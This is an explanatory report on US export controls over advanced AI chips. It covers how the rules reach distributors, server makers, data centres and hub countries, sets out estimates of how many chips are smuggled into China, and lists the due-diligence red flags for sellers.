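# Regulatory scrutiny of the AI chip supply chain beyond the manufacturer: distributors, server makers, cloud providers and hub countries

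## How does an AI chip travel from its designer to its user, and which laws apply on the way?

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the California company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China.

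The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or be passed on abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The chips fall mainly under EAR classification 3A090 and the servers containing them under 4A090, and both count as advanced computing items. BIS justifies the controls in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) on the grounds that such computing power can help China's armed forces design weapons and make military decisions faster.

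Nvidia seldom sells directly to the end users of its chips. Other companies make the chip, build it into a server, resell the server, ship it, house it and rent out its computing power, often in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia that serves as a hub for foreign customers. At any of these points, the hardware can be diverted to an unauthorised user or country. US regulators and prosecutors have therefore widened their attention from chip designers to companies further along the supply chain.

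### The route of one server

Three kinds of event can trigger a licence requirement: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending a file over a network counts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A server in Malaysia can therefore undergo a transfer without moving, if another company takes it over or its owner puts it to a different use.

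The table shows a common route for an Nvidia server. Contracts differ, and an order may skip a step or pass through several distributors.

| Step | Who usually owns the hardware | Who knows the next party | Event the law can attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (Nvidia, California) | No hardware yet; Nvidia owns the design | Nvidia chooses the chip factory | Export, when the design file goes abroad |
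| Fabrication (a foundry in Taiwan) | The foundry, until it delivers | The foundry knows the designer, rarely the final user | Reexport if the silicon crosses a border; transfer if another local company takes it over |
| Packaging and testing | The designer, which pays for the work | The packager knows where to deliver | Reexport or transfer |
| Server assembly (Supermicro or Dell, for example) | The server integrator, which buys the chips | The integrator knows who ordered the server | Export from a US plant; reexport from a foreign one |
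| Distributor | The distributor | The distributor knows its buyer; the integrator may not | Export, reexport or transfer |
| Freight forwarder | The seller or buyer; the forwarder only carries | The forwarder sees the name and address on the paperwork | Export or reexport |
| Data-centre operator | The operator, or a separate company that owns the servers | The operator knows its tenants | Transfer, on a change of user or use |
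| Tenant | The tenant owns no hardware | Only the tenant may know for whom it works | No shipment |

Each sale makes it harder for earlier sellers to know who the final user is. Nvidia knows the integrators it supplies, and an integrator knows the distributor or data centre that placed the order. But the integrator may find out who a distributor is buying for only if it asks.

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files a declaration called the Electronic Export Information. The agent may be a freight forwarder, which never owns the server. The declaration states whether the goods travel under a licence, under an exception or with no licence required. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds the filer responsible for the truth of the declaration, except where the filer reasonably relied on information from others. A false statement in the declaration may itself be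 a violation.

At the data centre, ownership can split again. When BIS revised its programme for pre-approved data centres in January 2025, it allowed for one company to own the building, others to provide physical or network security, another to own the servers and another to use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). An official who visits the building can therefore confirm that all the servers are in place without learning who is using them.

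The tenant can log in from anywhere. This remote access is hard to fit into laws about shipments. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with the November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which makes a large exception to it.

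### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia has no factory for its GPUs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, and a server built around them in Taiwan can reach a Malaysian data centre without passing through the United States. US law still applies to the server because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as though it were American if it is made directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security says essential equipment includes machines that only test the product.

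The rule has several versions for different kinds of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists them in columns for the technology or plant used to make the product, the product itself, and its intended destination or user. Advanced chips nearly always meet the first condition. In January 2025, BIS considered US technology, software and tools necessary to produce them, which is also why it expected controls on foreign factories to work.

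The last column used to limit the reach of the version for AI chips. A January 2025 rule removed that limit, so that all covered advanced computing items would be subject to the EAR worldwide, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* recounts. BIS has since repealed most of the rule but kept this change, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats its survival as a major development.

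These rules determine only whether an item is subject to the EAR. An item that is subject to them may still not need a licence, because that depends on its classification, destination, end user and end use (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). A buyer several sales removed from the factory may not know how a chip was made, so the EAR provide for a supplier to certify in writing that an item would be subject to them if it went to certain places or users. BIS publishes a model certificate, but using it is voluntary.

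### Which chips the law covers

Classification turns mainly on how fast a chip can calculate. The EAR's measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of two. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to make speeds at different lengths comparable.

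The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, a TPP of 15,832. For eight-bit numbers, that corresponds to 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second (2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832). A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and a rack of 72 reaches about 2,592,000, roughly as much as 164 H100s. Regulatory limits on total TPP therefore allow fewer machines as the machines become more powerful.

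TPP does not include memory, which matters a good deal in practice. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The thresholds in 3A090 combine TPP with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its area.

### Four grounds for needing a licence

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan holds one of those eight-GPU servers and has found a buyer. The sale might need a licence for any of four separate reasons.

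The destination is the plainest factor in whether an export needs a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries, including China, to which covered GPUs need one. The number was about 40 until November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but excluded recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent.

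The distributor can also need a licence because of where the buyer has its headquarters. For example, it needs one if the server is for the German office of a Chinese company, although Germany is not on the list. This rule covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Belarus, Cambodia and Lebanon among them. For these purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

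If the buyer is instead a Norwegian data-centre operator with no Chinese owner, the seller may still need a licence because of how the chips will be used. Since November 2026 a seller has needed one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to such restricted-country companies. Older end-use controls cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS stated that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for Chinese companies is a red flag for those uses, which means the seller must inquire before going ahead.

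The last ground for requiring a licence is that a party to the export is listed. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and other parties, wherever they are, to whom exports of specified items need a licence. In January 2025 it added 16 parties in connection with chip manufacturing, 14 listed under China and two under Singapore. A listed company can set up or buy another company under a different name, and BIS wrote a rule to extend such controls to affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended that rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

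The headquarters control covers items "for an entity" with a restricted-country headquarters. BIS now reads those words to cover more than items on their way to such a company, the meaning most readers had assumed, and this blurs the line between headquarters and end use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, the words have always covered purchases on such a company's behalf and data centres where it uses more than half of the computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about such past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some data-centre deals from before November 2026 were violations when the parties made them.

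Exporters can still ship goods that require a licence if BIS approves the application. BIS may review applications with a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case by case, so a change in review policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled goods stays the same.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first set of export controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It issued them as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rule required a licence to send chips above a performance threshold, and computers containing them, to China.

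BIS learned that chips just outside the threshold could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it, so in October 2023 it dropped the speed of connections between chips as a criterion and added performance density. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this change and the extension of the licence requirement to 43 countries, which was aimed at shipments through third countries. Under the headquarters control, introduced the same month, Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Renting them abroad still appeared to be lawful, and commentary in the National Law Review connects this with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

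In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and added a control on model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI model. Eighteen allied countries and territories had an exception. Many others faced national caps, though orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient a year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, though for the next year and a half companies had trouble telling which parts of the unenforced rule merely restated older duties.

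Policy towards China itself then loosened. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia would be able to sell the H200 to customers in China. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Sellers still need a licence. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

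The November 2026 rule took effect on the 19th. The National Law Review groups its provisions by three routes that a Chinese company without lawful access to the chips could still take: renting them in a data centre abroad, obtaining them by diversion through a third country, or designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. The rule places new controls on all three and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its issue, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in that title means artificial intelligence, which federal documents have renamed under an executive order.

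### Duties downstream and upstream

People in the field say that enforcement is moving downstream, meaning that companies that neither designed a chip nor first exported it now have legal duties over where it goes and who uses it, and face investigation if they neglect them. Some of these duties were always in the EAR. Since the first controls, it has been illegal for a distributor to reexport a server without a required licence, whatever Nvidia did or knew.

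The November 2026 rule extends this to hardware already in place. If a foreign data centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must obtain BIS's authorisation, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. Sellers must warn recipients of this requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers, but existing contracts may give them no right to that information.

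Downstream companies' duties apply in addition to the designer's own. Nvidia needs a licence for its own exports on the same four grounds as anyone else, and when it supplies a foreign data centre directly, it has to make the same inquiries as a distributor.

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 covers foundries and packagers. It addresses the risk that a factory does not know how powerful a chip is. BIS had told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the control threshold. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the design file. A customer can also order silicon just below the limit, then have another company package it into a product well above it.

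Under the rule, a foundry or packager must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled under 3A090, with a licence requirement worldwide, unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that the designer is on BIS's list of approved companies, which includes Nvidia. The second is that an approved packager, such as TSMC, attests that the finished product has a low enough transistor count. The third is that the designer qualifies as "authorised", which depends on a headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and on the foundry reporting its orders to BIS every quarter. Authorised designers were due to need a pending application for approved status after 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the deadline shortly before that date.

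The November 2026 rule narrowed these ways to avoid needing a licence for designers in higher-risk countries. Shipping a controlled chip anywhere now requires a licence if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The rule also affects designers outside China. Holland & Knight note that Israel lies outside the qualifying country groups, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

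## How many restricted chips reach China, and how is that estimated?

The US government has not published a count of the chips that reach China without a licence. Researchers estimate the number from court filings, press investigations, advertisements and customs records, and their ranges are wide. The most detailed recent estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI computing power. The institute estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, and is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

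An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. Researchers divide a chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by that of the H100, so Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 in these estimates. Like TPP, the unit doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to stay within US limits, counts as only 0.15, but the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates it as arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

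### The main estimates

Large-scale smuggling seems to be recent. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

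CNAS made its estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how much the totals vary. The model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and reexport them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers, and send some of what they buy to China. CNAS took the order sizes from press reports where it could, and describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases.

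ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

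Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving lawful supply chains and once from chips on sale in China. For the first estimate, it listed 12 alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Supermicro and the investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Neither set of allegations has been proved in court, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres.

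Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling it assumes has been detected. In a rough calculation, adding the middle of those two ranges to the ten smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have detected only a quarter of all smuggling, which raises it to about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate is largely a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

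The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also allows for buyers who import chips without a reseller. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Blending the two estimates gives the published figure of 660,000.

These studies agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The studies also rely on many of the same news reports and prosecutions. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

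### Planned data centres in western China

Chinese official documents provide evidence independent of smuggling cases. In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported plans for data centres in western China that would house more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company disclosures, and confirmed one building site at the edge of the Gobi Desert, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Tom's Hardware counts 39 projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. One state-owned centre in Xinjiang's Yiwu County was to hold about 70% of the computing capacity.

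These chips are only planned. A developer may fail to obtain them, or may name a sought-after model in its application to attract approval and investment. At the time, US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Bloomberg's sources doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000 chips.

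By October 2026, officials had changed their minds and believed that smugglers had moved at least the 115,000 chips in those plans, according to a later Bloomberg report that Dent (2026) summarises in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Officials have not published a method for either figure. The newer figure is a minimum and lies below the medians of all three research estimates, so it is consistent with them but does little to narrow the range.

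Documents about finished installations are stronger evidence, particularly if someone can match them to a sale. Bloomberg matched 22 Dell servers at a site in Shanghai. It found the servers listed in filings to the Chinese authorities, then checked their serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* adds that nobody has established how the servers got there, and that Aperia denies wrongdoing.

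Purchase records can also miss many restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its total would exclude a contract for "a server" with no model number.

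### Sellers, smugglers and customs records

Sellers in China can advertise fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. CNAS searched three online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers can advertise the same stock, and brokers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain.

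Interviews reveal deals that never appear online. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited interviews by the news site The Information with people in eight smuggling networks. He says each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers may boast, though, and two middlemen may describe the same shipment. Contracts help check these accounts, and the Financial Times used dozens of them, along with company filings and interviews, to conclude that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* describes distributors selling ready-to-install racks for about $489,000, roughly 50% above the US price. Epoch AI warns that some of these may be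 the same servers as in the Supermicro prosecution.

Customs data cover far more trade but in less detail. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because the exporter has a reason to hide the shipment and the Chinese importer does not, but two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Customs codes are also too broad to separate an AI server from a cheap laptop, as Tom's Hardware notes. C4ADS looked for individual shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, and found 50 between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million.

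ChinaTalk estimates lawful sales from company revenue, which is a good measure of them. Revenue is a poor measure of diversion because the chips may not go to the customer's address. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

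### What the prosecutions add

GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* counts roughly six chip-smuggling cases brought by the US Justice Department by December 2026. In the largest, prosecutors allege that three people linked to Supermicro arranged for about $2.5 billion of servers to go to a Southeast Asian company that served as a front for buyers in China. Supermicro is not a defendant (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). A Texas investigation concerned at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. Quartz (2026) lists another case involving millions of dollars of GPUs sent through Malaysia and Thailand.

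These sums shouldn't be added up because they measure different things. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything sold to the alleged front company. Prosecutors specify that $510 million worth of those servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers the company ordered ended up there. News reports use either figure for the same case. In the Texas case, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to a plea deal, are believed to have reached China. Its figures for other H100 cases imply a price of $25,000 a chip, which would make those chips worth about $44 million, compared with the $160 million in the headlines.

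Including wire payments in an estimate can also count the same goods twice. If a Chinese buyer pays a reseller $10 million for servers, adding the payment to the value of the servers counts one sale twice. The price also depends on the stage of the sale. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices in China are 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

Charged cases can give only a minimum for the number of restricted chips reaching China, because prosecutors charge only what they have found and think they can prove. Charges often come long after the shipments, and prosecutors may never learn of schemes that succeeded. Even the minimum is valid only if the allegations are true and the chips arrived. This is why Epoch AI calls its own list of cases, which includes press reports, neither a floor nor a ceiling.

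Epoch AI's estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion at the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case. The three US cases above total about $2.7 billion, even if every server reached China. Epoch AI's estimate already assumes that most smuggling goes undetected, so the difference is not independent evidence of hidden smuggling.

### Nvidia's replies

For a long time Nvidia disputed that there was significant smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and argued that a system weighing nearly two tonnes was too large to hide. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times, contrasts this with an indictment in Taiwan. Prosecutors there accuse a group of using forklifts and shipping containers to send 74 servers with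 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million, to China.

Huang has since dropped the denial. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintains that Nvidia complied with the law and that the chips are diverted several sales later, among its customers' customers (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

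Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems are of little use because it provides no support or repairs for them. In June 2026, Huang told shareholders that data centres built with diverted chips would fail (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). ChinaTalk also doubts how much smuggled hardware can work in very large clusters, and says it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair it. But buyers knew they would get no official support and still paid about 50% more than US customers. Some sellers in the Financial Times investigation offered to test the racks for them. None of the studies measures how often smuggled systems fail. Failures may make each chip less valuable, but they do not reduce the number that reached China.

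Another reply, from Nvidia to Bloomberg, is that Chinese buyers can get Huawei chips at home and don't need costly smuggled ones. China does make a lot of AI chips, but its developers have mostly chosen American hardware for training models. Of 22 notable Chinese models for which CNAS had data in 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI attributes the preference partly to unstable and poorly documented software for the domestic chips, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Licence applications also suggest that Chinese buyers want American chips. Companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

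### How much of China's computing power is smuggled?

Chinese companies can obtain computing power by smuggling chips, buying foreign chips lawfully, buying chips made in China, or renting chips in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk is the only one of these studies to estimate all four, and the shares below come from its medians.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
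| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk got nearly the same total by working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models, but it trusts that result only to within a factor of ten.

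Excluding rented chips, the smuggled share rises to about a quarter. Epoch AI also leaves out rented chips but puts the share at roughly a third, because its estimate of smuggling is higher. At the top of Epoch's range, more than half of the AI computing power inside China would be smuggled.

Lawful imports may have grown substantially since these estimates. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved the sale of almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies in six months. They include Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 by this measure, and a comparable chip from AMD. If all of them arrived, they would supply more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. But a licence only permits a sale, and it is unclear how many of the chips have reached China.

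The rented share is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk estimated it from individual projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and added an allowance for projects it had not found. The four large US cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That figure covers all kinds of data centres, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of AI chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because long distances cause delays, but analysts in the Korea Times article say these companies already use Southeast Asian data centres for training.

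## What must sellers of chips and servers find out about their customers?

A company that sells, ships or finances advanced computing items must learn enough about the deal to tell whether the deal needs a licence. The paperwork usually gives the item's classification and destination. The company also needs to know who owns the customer, where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether anyone involved is on a US list, and who will use the computing power. Often the customer is the only source for these facts, so much of the law concerns when a seller can rely on what the customer says.

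### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a company has knowledge of something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen, even if the company isn't certain. BIS can infer this awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. The regulations treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as meaning the same as "knowledge".

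BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns sellers that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 40 servers to a company that promises to install them in Kuala Lumpur. The buyer then asks the distributor to send the invoice to Shenzhen and arrange technicians who can work there. If the sales manager decides not to ask why, the distributor may have knowledge of a diversion even though nobody has told it of one. BIS's older general guidance also tells companies not to instruct sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use.

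Once BIS has published a warning sign, a seller who encounters it will find it harder to claim that nothing looked unusual. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read the May 2025 documents as preparation for more enforcement based on high probability. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* similarly argues that BIS passed its own knowledge on to the industry when it announced, in a notice issued the same day, that Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend probably broke US rules.

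### Criminal and civil liability

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to violate the EAR wilfully. Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation prohibited it. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation.

BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. The Entity List works by strict liability, so a company that sells to a listed party without a required licence is liable even if it didn't know about the listing. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) explains that knowledge still affects the size of the penalty.

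The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and the Commerce Department had raised it for inflation to $374,474 by 2025. The fixed sum hardly matters for AI hardware, because twice the price of one modern eight-GPU server exceeds it. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in any item subject to the EAR.

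Some civil violations require knowledge because the licence requirement itself includes it. A distributor that sends servers to a Malaysian company without the licence that Malaysia now requires is liable whatever it believed. But if it sends them to a Norwegian data centre that serves Chinese companies above the limit, it breaks the data-centre rule only if it has knowledge of that use. The broad definition of knowledge therefore matters most in sales to places where no licence would otherwise be needed.

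Foreign companies can lose access to US technology even if they have broken no rules. BIS warns that it may add a company to the Entity List for acting against US security interests, for example by training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence. According to WilmerHale's account of the November 2026 rule, BIS wants companies that violated the older headquarters control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

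### Distributors, integrators, forwarders and banks

Server integrators and distributors must each check their own buyers. A distributor must do this even if the integrator was allowed to sell to it.

BIS recommends that sellers ask a distributor whether it will use, stock or resell the hardware, and who any buyers will be. It also recommends that the distributor sign an undertaking to follow the EAR and pass the same requirements to its customers. For new customers, BIS advises sellers to obtain an end-user certificate that names every party to the deal and describes the intended use. A seller that ignores these recommendations will find it harder to show that it had no reason to know of a diversion.

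General Prohibition 10 bars anyone, including freight forwarders and banks, from selling, financing, storing, transporting, forwarding or otherwise servicing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A bank with such knowledge can therefore violate the EAR by financing the purchase of a server. Freshfields (2025) discusses the same prohibition for Chinese-made chips, where even using an unlawfully made chip can be a violation.

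BIS says that US persons, including US banks and their staff, may also need a licence to provide a service that helps train an AI model for a company from a restricted country, if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

A freight forwarder and a bank each know only part of the deal. The forwarder has the delivery address and can notice when a customer changes it at the last minute. The bank knows who is paying and can notice when the money for a Malaysian company's servers comes from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. Neither fact proves diversion, but either may be enough to require the forwarder or bank that notices it to ask questions.

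### The red flags for AI chips

BIS's May 2025 guidance lists 11 red flags for AI chips, in addition to the general ones in the EAR. It separately lists checks that sellers should make. The table pairs each red flag with the check that best addresses it.

| What the seller notices | What the seller can check |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | When the customer was incorporated |
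| The customer received some before that date, but far more afterwards | Whether its business explains the increase |
| A large order is going to a home address | Where the customer will use the chips |
| The company has little online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language | The company's business licence |
| The installation address is unknown, or the customer will not identify its headquarters or ultimate parent | Both addresses and the ownership structure |
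| The consignee is, for example, a mail centre or freight forwarder with no need for many AI chips | Who the end user is |
| The customer's address is the same as, or similar to, that of a listed party | Its owners and its links to that party |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Where the end user actually works |
| The purchaser is in a country to which the chips need a licence | Whether BIS has granted one |
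| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | A written statement, preferably with a site visit or independent audit |
| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | A written statement about whose AI models it trains |

The first red flag applies to any AI company founded after October 2022, which includes a large part of the industry, so it is weak evidence by itself. Smugglers can easily avoid some of the others. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that defendants in a smuggling case created fake websites and falsified information, according to ETV Bharat's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports To China* (2026). A power supply is harder to fake if someone visits the site.

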